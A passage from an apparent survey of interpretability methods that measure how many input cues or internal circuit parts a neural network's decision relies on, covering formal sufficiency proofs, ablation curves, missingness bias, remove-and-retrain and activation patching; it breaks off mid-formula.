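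Their method, called *abstraction-refinement*, starts with a version of the network in which many units are merged. Any subset of cues that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If the method can't prove that a subset remains sufficient without a given cue, it looks for values that change the merged network's decision and tries them on the original. If they change the original's decision too, the cue has to stay. If not, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. This cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets, but explaining one photograph of a traffic sign still took almost three hours on average.

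Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, release many pixels at once. This requires care because several pixels may each be harmless alone but change the decision together, as any six cues can under "majority". For each rival class *i*, FAME computes an upper limit *bᵢ* on how far the rival's score can exceed the winning score with every pixel at its present value. This limit is negative if the winning class is provably ahead. FAME also computes the most that each pixel *j* could add to that limit, *cᵢⱼ*. A set *A* of pixels is safe to release if

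*bᵢ* + Σ *cᵢⱼ* ≤ 0 for every rival class *i*,

where the sum runs over the pixels in *A*. The winning class's lead works like a budget, and each released pixel uses up some of it. FAME releases the cheapest pixels first, recalculates the limits for a smaller set of possible changes, and repeats. An exact method called VeriX+ can then test what remains.

### How many pixels the proofs need

Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+ alone with VeriX+ run after FAME on networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before it. The third column gives the most that a free pixel's brightness could change in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

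| Images | Network | Allowed change | Pixels held: VeriX+ alone | Pixels held: FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 0.05 | 280 | 224 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 0.05 | 160 | 114 |
| Traffic signs | Fully connected | 0.01 | 313 | 333 |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional | 0.01 | 338 | 322 |

The digit images have 784 pixels, so the proofs after FAME held 29% of the pixels fixed for one network and 14% for the other. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Bassan and colleagues report holding an average of 308 of 1,024 pixels fixed, although each free pixel could move by only 0.001. Using a masking search, Carter and colleagues found that about 25 pixels were enough for confident decisions on the same dataset. The two studies used different networks, but they also used different tests, and a proof has to cover every combination of small changes.

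The count of 308 pixels partly reflects the speed of the program, so it should not be read as the number of pixels these decisions depend on. Bassan and colleagues stopped each search after 1,000 seconds and counted every pixel that the search had not yet released. The standard method, which would reach the same subset if given enough time, still had 449 pixels left at that point.

The order of removal also affects the subset's size. Using the same network and standard of proof on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found subsets averaging 153 pixels when they tried to remove the least sensitive pixels first, 176 when they ordered pixels by Shapley values, and 231 when they followed the image's stored order. The table above shows a similar gap, between 280 and 224 pixels, although VeriX+ checked for minimality in both cases. All these methods aim for a minimal subset, which may not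 be the smallest one possible.

The allowed change has an even larger effect. For digits, raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average subset from 59 to 219 pixels. A version of "majority" shows why. Its cues can take any value between 0 and 1, and their total must be at least 6. All eleven cues start at 1, and each free cue may fall by up to *r*. If *r* is 1, six cues must be held, as in the original rule. If *r* is 0.6, three are enough, and if *r* is 0.5, one is. If *r* is below about 0.45, no cues need to be held.

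An image that no small change can push into another class would also have a count of zero. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their averages, so the table covers only decisions that small changes can overturn. If free pixels could take any value, the smallest sufficient subset would be at least as large as it is for small changes. But the reported subsets may be larger than the smallest ones for small changes, so their sizes aren't lower limits on the count when free pixels can take any value.

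### Testing anchors and masked subsets with proofs

Bassan and colleagues also used their verifier to check subsets found by other methods. They computed anchors and masked subsets for 100 images from each dataset and tested whether small changes to the other pixels could alter the decision. The shares that proved sufficient were:

| Images | Anchors | Masked subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 22% |
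| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 17% | 6% |

The remaining subsets may also have been sufficient, since a verifier that works with ranges can fail to prove something true. The results are still striking because the allowed changes were so small. An anchor may preserve the prediction when another photograph covers the free pixels, yet fail when someone carefully adjusts each of those pixels by a hundredth of the brightness scale. The photograph changes the image much more, but it isn't designed to push every pixel in the most damaging direction.

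*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) had earlier tested anchors over all possible inputs. It used boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, rather than neural networks. The inputs were tabular data with few columns, so it could also find the smallest sufficient subsets. The last three columns of the table give average numbers of cues.

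| Data | Cues available | Anchors that fail on some input | In the anchor | In a minimal proved subset | In the smallest proved subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Loans | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

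An anchor can fail on some inputs and still be valid, because exceptions are allowed in up to 5% of samples. But the anchors for German credit understate how many cues can affect the decision. They contain about two cues on average, whereas at least six are needed to guarantee it.

On the loan data, by contrast, anchors and proofs both give between 1 and 1.5 cues out of nine, and 97% of the anchors hold for every possible input. Ribeiro and colleagues had noticed that, for boosted trees trained on the same kind of data, a very high or very low credit score was enough to determine the prediction. When sampling and proof give nearly the same small number, the sampling distribution can't explain it, and the evidence for a frugal policy is much stronger.

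### Worst cases that never happen

Proof-based counts may include cues that matter only on inputs that will never occur in practice. A pixel with a tiny effect can enter the explanation because hundreds of such effects, all in the same direction, would change the decision. Real noise almost never combines this way. The jump from 59 to 219 pixels supports this objection, since allowing slightly more noise is unlikely to have made the network use almost four times as many pixels to recognise the same digits.

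Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, raise the same problem for tables. A proof normally considers every combination of values, including husbands who aren't married. They extracted rules such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married" from the data and ignored inputs that broke them. Some of their models were *binarised* neural networks, in which weights and internal values take only two levels. The average sizes of the smallest sufficient subset and the smallest set that can flip the decision changed as follows:

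| Data | Sufficient: all inputs | Sufficient: possible inputs | Flipping: all inputs | Flipping: possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Loans | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The sufficient subsets shrank because there were fewer inputs on which they could fail, and the flipping sets grew because some of the easiest ways to flip a decision were impossible. For income, requiring proof over all inputs more than doubled the count. On the loan data, Yu and colleagues found that boosted trees needed 1.99 cues over all inputs, while networks trained on the same data needed 4.36.

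Excluding impossible inputs also changes what the count means. Yu and colleagues describe a majority vote among three cues, of which the first two are yes and the third is no. The output is yes, and if every combination of cues is possible, the two yes cues form the only minimal sufficient subset. But if the first two cues are always yes whenever the third is no, then holding the third at no is enough to guarantee a yes, even though it is a vote against that output. The proof is valid, but it relies on a regularity in the data as well as on the network's policy, so a small count no longer shows that the network makes little use of the other cues.

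A weaker test leaves sufficiency unproved, however, and the exceptions aren't always unusual inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a very simple boosted-tree model to classify animals and computed an anchor for a pit viper. According to the anchor, animals without hair, milk, teeth or fins are reptiles. But the same data included a toad that met all four conditions, and the model classified it as an amphibian. A provably sufficient subset needed six cues, including having a tail and having no legs. Proofs can also fail if they rely on rules extracted from data, because those rules can be wrong, although the ones Yu and colleagues used were more than 99% accurate on new data.

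Some evidence also suggests that proofs don't just pick out noise. In the traffic-sign photographs, 93% of the pixels in Bassan and colleagues' provable subsets lay within the area people had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for anchors. Signs fill much of each photograph in that collection, so a high share is partly to be expected. An adversary could also exploit pixels on the sign.

The strength of the evidence from a proof depends on how many cues it holds fixed. If a proof shows that fixing three cues guarantees a decision whatever values the others take, realistic or not, then the decision needs no more than those three, and objections about noise don't change that. A proof that holds 300 pixels fixed is much weaker evidence that a decision depends on many cues, because the order of removal, an imprecise verifier or a time limit could each have inflated the number.

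### Trained explanations and repeated decisions

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains a network to output a subset of its own input cues. This takes a single run instead of hundreds of calls to a verifier, but the subset is not guaranteed to be sufficient, so it would still need to be checked with a verifier or fresh samples. As with the sparse last layers, an ordinary network for the same task may depend on more cues.

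Most of this work concerns single classifications, but some networks estimate a quantity or control a machine. Their outputs rarely repeat exactly, so Bassan and colleagues call a subset of input features sufficient if the output stays within a chosen distance of the original. For a network from an aircraft navigation system, their method found sufficient subsets averaging 699 features and took 36 seconds, compared with more than two hours for an earlier method.

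A controller also acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks Within Reactive Systems* (2023) extends provable explanations to such runs and tests them on navigation tasks. Here a cue is a reading at a particular step, such as a robot's distance from a wall at the third step. Combining sufficient subsets found separately for each step may give a larger set than necessary. If the robot's position and action at one step determine its position at the next, holding the first position already fixes the second. The paper uses such constraints between steps to rule out impossible sequences, which also reduces the verifier's work.

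Counting cues over a whole run also requires choosing a unit, such as sensors or readings. A robot that uses the same distance sensor for ten steps depends on one sensor but up to ten readings. If its policy is to turn whenever that sensor shows a nearby wall, each decision may depend on few cues while the explanation of the run grows with each step.

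## Ablation curves and what replaces a removed cue

Proving that a set of cues is sufficient can take hours for one photograph. A much faster test is to rank the cues, remove them in that order and record the network's output after each removal. The curve shows how many cues must be removed before the decision changes. But an experimenter can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place, and in some networks the replacement changes the output more than the loss of the cue does.

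### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define two curves for images. *Deletion* starts from the whole image and removes pixels from the most important downwards. *Insertion* starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. Both plot the network's probability for the class it originally chose. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which for *T* steps is

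area = (1/2*T*) Σ [ *f*(*xₜ*) + *f*(*xₜ₊₁*) ],

where *xₜ* is the image after *t* steps and the sum runs from *t* = 0 to *T* − 1. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

The areas under the ablation curves depend only on the order of the attribution scores, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. Two attribution maps with the same ranking get the same areas, even if one puts nearly all the attribution on a single pixel and the other spreads it out. This helps when counting cues because the result depends on the network's responses, not on how concentrated the scores are.

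We can get a count from a curve by choosing a threshold, such as the point where the decision changes, and reading off the number of cues there. The table lists these counts for the four rules on the all-yes input. Removing a cue means switching it to "no", so insertion starts with every cue at "no".

| Rule | Deletion changes the decision at cue | Insertion secures it at cue | Deletion area | Insertion area |
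|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes | 11 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All yes | 1 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Majority | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best cue first | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The deletion count is the size of the smallest set of cues whose reversal flips the decision, and the insertion count is the size of the smallest sufficient subset. Both curves are needed to tell the three rules apart, because "best cue first" has a count of one on both, "any yes" has a count of one only on the insertion curve, and "all yes" has a count of one only on the deletion curve.

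An area converts into a count only if the output changes in a single step. If removing each of the eleven cues lowered the output by the same amount, the area would be 0.50, the same as for "majority", even though the output would not drop sharply at any single cue. Publishing the curve and the threshold is safer than publishing the area.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text

Researchers who work with text often report single points on these curves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of text tasks for testing explanations, define two scores. If *p* is the probability of the class that the network predicted from the full text *x*, and *r* is a selected group of words, then

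comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*),

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the network loses confidence without the selected words. A *low* sufficiency score means that the selected words are nearly enough to maintain its confidence. The sufficiency score measures a loss of confidence under one kind of removal and, unlike a sufficient subset in the strict sense, doesn't guarantee anything.

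Together, the two scores can distinguish the four rules even when *r* is only the top-ranked cue. If we count a yes as a probability of 1 and remove cues by reversing them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0 for "any yes" and both 1 for "all yes". Comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 1 for "majority", and these values are swapped for "best cue first".

DeYoung and colleagues average each score over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also report the scores for a random ranking, for comparison. Some of their results, with LIME as the ranking method, were:

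| Task | Tokens per text | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Checking a claim against a text | 327 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

For the two longer kinds of text, the top-ranked tokens alone almost preserve the prediction, yet removing them lowers its probability by only about 0.2. This is closest to "any yes", because the selected words contain enough evidence and the rest of the text contains more. For the short sentence pairs, both scores are high, which is closer to "all yes". The comparison between tasks is rough, though, because tokens are selected as a percentage of the text. One percent of a film review is about eight tokens, while even 5%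 of a sentence pair is less than one.

### How a poor ranking inflates the count

Under "best cue first", the decision changes when the best cue is removed, wherever the ranking puts it. If the ranking puts that cue last, both curves give a count of eleven. A random ranking puts it sixth on average, so the rule would look like "majority" on both curves. The ranking doesn't affect the other three rules on the all-yes input, because their cues are interchangeable.

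The effect can be large in real networks. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens in sentence pairs and measured how much confidence BERT lost. The average loss was 44 percentage points when integrated gradients chose the tokens and 20 when LIME did. Hase and colleagues also searched directly for good selections, starting from ten random ones and keeping each change that helped. With these selections, BERT was 1.7 points more confident than on the full text. The network and the numbers of tokens kept were the same for each method, so a count based on integrated gradients would have been far too high.

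Trying random selections and keeping the best one did nearly as well on this task, and it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. Anyone who reports a large cue count from a ranking should therefore check whether a modest random search finds a smaller set.

### Neutral and opposing replacements

Reversal works for yes/no cues, but a pixel or a word has no obvious opposite. Researchers usually replace the pixel or word with something meant to be neutral, such as black, grey or a placeholder word. The next table shows the two curves again, with removed cues set to a neutral value. As in the masking search, yes is 1, no is 0 and a removed cue is 0.5.

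| Rule | Deletion changes the decision at cue | Insertion secures it at cue |
|---|---|---|
| Any yes | never | 0 |
| All yes | 1 | 11 |
| Majority | 11 | 1 |
| Best cue first | 11 | 1 |

"Best cue first" and "majority" now both have counts of 11 and 1, the same as "any yes" under reversal. As in the masking search, any single cue is sufficient under these two rules when the others are neutral, so the decision doesn't change until the last cue is removed. Neutral replacement therefore can't distinguish a rule in which one cue outranks all the others from an equal vote, but reversal can.

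Replacing each removed cue with a random yes or no, with equal probability, gives a third result. Once the best cue is removed, "best cue first" outputs yes 50% of the time, and removing the rest makes no further difference. "Majority" still outputs yes 98% of the time after six removals and falls to 50% only when all eleven cues are removed.

Recording the score behind the decision recovers some of the information that a neutral value hides. When the best cue becomes neutral, yes's lead over no falls by half under "best cue first" but by only one eleventh under "majority". The score reveals this difference because both rules add up their cues. In a network that combines cues in more complicated ways, a drop in the score when other cues are neutral may not predict which cue would determine the decision if they disagreed.

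None of these replacements suits every purpose. Setting the other cues to neutral values shows how a cue affects the decision on its own, and setting them to opposing values shows whether it outweighs them.

Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with constant values for deletion but start from a blurred image for insertion. They found that adding pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval region that looks like a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids sharp edges and gave every method they tested a higher insertion score. Blurring a small region doesn't help with deletion, where the class probability should fall as quickly as possible, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

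Adding pixels to a blurred image and replacing removed pixels with a constant patch are sensible choices for comparing attribution methods, but both lower the count of cues. A blurred image already contains the rough shapes and colours, so the network reaches the threshold with fewer added pixels. A constant patch removes those shapes and may add a distracting edge, so the network stops predicting the class after fewer removals.

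### What black patches do to image classifiers

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much of the damage comes from the replacement. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gradually removed patches from the inputs to two networks of similar size. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a transformer that receives each patch as a separate token, they could leave out the tokens without replacing them.

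When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The black squares themselves acted as cues, a distortion that Jain and colleagues call *missingness bias*. Removing the least relevant patches first also changed ResNet-50's predictions quickly, and once a quarter of the image was black, they had little to do with the photograph. ViT-S kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

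The bias can make a deletion curve useless for ranking cues. Jain and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and ViT-S by removing top-ranked patches according to four rankings. Three were LIME rankings from the network itself, a copy trained from a different random start, and the other architecture, and the fourth was random. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking had the most effect and the random one had little. LIME's top patches for ResNet-50 also depended on the replacement colour. Across eight colours, the top patches for any two overlapped barely more than random picks would.

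A deletion count for such a convolutional network thus partly measures how many black squares the network can tolerate. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches removed, it became much less sensitive to black patches, and its own ranking again did better than the others. The same training hardly changed ViT-S.

Some of the contrast may come from the networks rather than the method of removal. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment that removed half of the image regions at random. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while a transformer, DeiT-S, kept 70%. Transformers may be better at ignoring gaps and may also need less of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) presents dropping tokens as a way to remove image regions without any missingness bias. But even a perfectly clean removal is neutral, so it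 misses the same things as the halfway values in the table.

The bias also appears outside photographs of objects. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on altered and on complete inputs:

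bias = Σ *q*(*c*) ln [ *q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*) ],

where *q*(*c*) is the share of altered inputs that the network assigns to class *c* and *p*(*c*) is the share of complete ones. If "tumour" and "healthy" are equally common predictions on complete scans and 90% of altered scans come out as "healthy", the bias is 0.37. A value of zero shows only that the overall shares match. A network could change half of its individual answers and still score zero, as long as the changes cancelled out.

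Their remedy corrects the network's outputs without changing the network. They use a linear formula to adjust the network's class scores on an altered input. They fit the formula so that the adjusted scores give the class the network chose for the complete input. On medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data, this correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. Replacing features with averages gave inconsistent results. For boosted trees, using their built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of three datasets.

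Since the correction is meant to restore the original decision, it might also make fewer cues look sufficient, so reports should give the count with and without it. Sridhar and colleagues found that the severity of the bias depends strongly on the fraction of the input that is missing, and they recommend a separate correction for each fraction. This complicates the search for frugal decisions, because the evidence that a few cues are enough always comes from inputs with nearly everything else removed, where the replacement can distort the output most.

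### Removing words

Words seem easier to remove than pixels, because a text with a word missing is still a text. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of doing it on two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, and two tasks, training ten copies of each network per task. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random by

- telling the network's attention mechanism to ignore them,
- replacing them with a special mask token,
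- cutting them out and closing the gap,
- setting their internal representation to zero, or
- averaging the network's predictions over plausible substitutes proposed by a language model.

Ignoring the tokens or replacing them with the mask token reduced accuracy the least. Deleting tokens was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method, replacing them with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse, and averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points worse.

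Hase and colleagues use accuracy to indicate how unfamiliar the altered text is to the network, but the low accuracy with plausible substitutes may partly be due to opposing cues, which a neutral mask never supplies. A substitute chosen to fit the sentence should be more familiar to the network than a row of mask tokens, but it can add evidence for another answer. For example, if a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", that word is a good reason for the network to change its answer.

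Hase and colleagues also argue that when an experimenter replaces words and a given trained network's output changes, the replacement unambiguously caused the change, even if the new text is unfamiliar to the network. They are disputing the claim, often made, that unfamiliar inputs make it unclear whether the network lost information or was merely confused. Asking what would have happened if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different network with different training data.

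Their own objection is that the answer may depend on things that shouldn't affect an explanation. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a mask token, which the network never saw while learning the task. Its output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate, yet every word's attribution score is computed by comparison with that output.

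They therefore add an altered copy of each text to the training data, with most of its tokens removed and the correct answer unchanged. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average and made the networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered texts. The five-way comparison also lost most of its importance, since the methods they retested now gave nearly the same results. (They left out averaging over substitutes, which is too slow to use in training.)

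The training also changed how confident networks were when given only the few best tokens. On the sentence pairs, the best selections had raised confidence by 1.7 points over the full text in ordinary networks, but in the newly trained ones they left it 14.2 points lower. Hase and colleagues explain that fragments that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when fragments are unfamiliar to the network. This fits the earlier finding that questions that could be cut to two words needed about five once a network had learned to be unsure about fragments. On yes/no questions about a passage, however, the best selections did slightly better after the training, so unfamiliar input doesn't make every decision seem to depend on fewer cues than it does.

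### Remove and retrain

A more radical response is to train a new network for each degree of removal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in all of the images with the average colour.
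3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five new networks each time.

The new networks are trained on images with average-coloured gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar inputs. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of complete ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the images, so lost information can't explain the original network's drop in accuracy.

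Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) reduced the accuracy of retrained networks no more than removing random pixels did. This held on ImageNet and on two collections of photographs, one of birds and one of food. The same rankings had appeared to work when the networks were not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting scores, did far better than random.

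Retraining the network on inputs with the cue removed means that those inputs are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then measures what any network of that design could learn from the remaining data rather than what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are evaluating a different network, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as mainly an indicator of the dataset's key features.

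The two questions can have very different answers when the input contains eleven identical copies of one cue. If the original network uses only the first copy, reversing that copy flips its decision, so its count is one. But a network retrained without the first copy will use the second, and accuracy won't fall until all eleven are gone. Hooker and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed.

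The opposite problem appears in their validation test. They generated data with 16 cues, only four of which carried the signal, while all 16 shared a much larger random disturbance. They then removed the 12 cues without signal first, an order they describe as the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the signal cues. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

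The early fall can also be read as a sign that the original model's decisions do depend on the 12 cues without signal. A linear model that fits such data well has to subtract the disturbance, and these cues help estimate it. A retrained model can manage without them because the four signal cues are enough to cancel the disturbance among themselves. The curve without retraining therefore correctly shows that the original model uses more than four cues, even though retraining correctly shows that the data contain four informative ones.

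### Information in the shape of the gap

In ROAR, the positions of the removed pixels can reveal the class, as they can for networks retrained on selected pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also notes this weakness. If a ranking method always removed the left side of cat photographs and the right side of dog photographs, a new network could tell cats from dogs from the missing side alone.

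*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* separates the two kinds of evidence with *mutual information*, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask that marks the removed pixels and *x′* the altered image, then

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*).

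The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the experimenter wants. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the altered image hides. If every removed pixel is the same flat colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information leaks into the result. The paper's alternative, *remove and debias* (ROAD), fills the gaps so that the mask is harder to recognise. Researchers still use it to check ordinary deletion and insertion curves, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

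Hiding the mask doesn't solve everything, because the shape of a gap also determines how much of the object it destroys. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle, and retrained a network each time. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

| Pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
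|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Neither removing scattered pixels nor removing a rectangle of pixels uses any knowledge of the network, yet pushing accuracy below 50% requires removing more than 90% of the pixels in the first case and less than 30% in the second. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so when the removed pixels are scattered, the remaining pixels nearby still carry almost all of it. A pixel count from such a curve therefore means little unless the shape of the removed area is also reported.

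Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels, which made the removed pixels clump together. Blurring can't add information about the network to a map, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They recommend reporting how patchy or smooth each map is alongside its score.

They also construct a case in which an explanation unrelated to the network scores well under retraining. There are two cues, and the correct answer always equals the first. One attribution method attributes the decision to whichever cue the network uses, which is the first for some networks and the second for others. Another attributes it to the first cue whatever the network. The second method scores higher under retraining, because removing the first cue always removes the answer from the input.

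### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small text classifiers, but researchers now apply the same scores to large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six models. It notes that deleting tokens can make the input unfamiliar, so many programs replace them with a baseline token to keep the length stable.

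Another approach is to remove tokens only partly. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" scores, which are computed by setting random parts of each token's internal representation to zero. For sufficiency, the chance of keeping each part equals the token's attribution score, and for comprehensiveness it equals one minus that score. This avoids abrupt gaps, but the result again depends on the size of the attribution scores. A method that gives every token a score near 1 would keep nearly the whole text and appear to have found sufficient cues. Counting cues therefore requires keeping the same total amount for every method, the kind of control that *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces.

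That paper also finds that different methods do best on the two scores for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its own method, Grad-ELLM, was best on average at finding tokens whose removal changes the output. Methods with more concentrated attributions, such as integrated gradients, were sometimes better at finding a few tokens that preserve the prediction. The paper recommends using several measures.

Language models may be able to answer from memory, a difficulty that rarely arises with small classifiers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the most important sentences from prompts and checked whether the new output still supported the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the models could write plausible text from memory. A flat deletion curve can therefore mean that many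 sentences each suffice, as under "any yes", or that the model can answer without any of them. Running the model on the question without the supporting text helps to distinguish these cases. If the answer stays the same, none of the supporting sentences was needed, and an insertion curve would give a count of zero.

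## How large a circuit the decision needs

Removing cues from the input shows what a decision depends on, but not how the network arrives at it. Researchers also apply the same two tests, keeping and removing, to the network's internal parts. They look for a *circuit*, a subset of parts and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the experimenter overwrites everything else. A small circuit is easier to study than a large one, but it does not necessarily mean that the decision is simple. Circuit size is the number of parts in the circuit, not the number of cues the decision depends on, and it varies with how closely the circuit must match the full network.

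### A circuit for choosing between two names

A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

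Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers contains 12 *attention heads*, which move information from one word's position to another, and one *MLP*, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Every head and MLP reads from a running total at each position and adds its output to that total. Each can therefore read the output of any earlier part, and one can draw the network as a graph with an *edge* from each part to every later part that reads it.

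*Activation patching* tests one piece of this graph. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network:

1. Run the original, or *clean*, prompt and store the output of every part.
2. Run a *corrupted* prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer, for example because it contains other names, and store the outputs again.
3. Run one of the two prompts once more, but replace the output of a single part with the output stored from the other prompt.

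Replacing a part's output in the clean run with its output from the corrupted run tests whether the part is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. The results depend on the corrupted output used, just as the results of replacing pixels depend on the replacement value, such as grey.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a refinement that makes the replacement only along chosen connections. They found three heads in the late layers, the *name movers*, that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four other heads steer the name movers away from "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated and pass the position where it first appeared to these four heads.

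The whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of its original value.

The count of 26 heads excludes all the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running. Removing every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. But reproducing the answer takes fewer than 26 heads. A circuit of 13 came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the larger circuit did. The other 13 include two heads that make the right name less likely and eight that normally contribute little. An account of how the model works should include them, but a search for the fewest parts that give the right answer would drop them.

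### Scoring edges and the faithfulness curve

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if one counts separately the three kinds of input that each head takes. Patching them one at a time would take 32,491 runs for each prompt. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from gradients. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, use a version based on integrated gradients. The score of the edge from part *i* to part *j* is

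*sᵢⱼ* = [ *hᵢ*(*x*) − *hᵢ*(*x̃*) ] · *gⱼ*,

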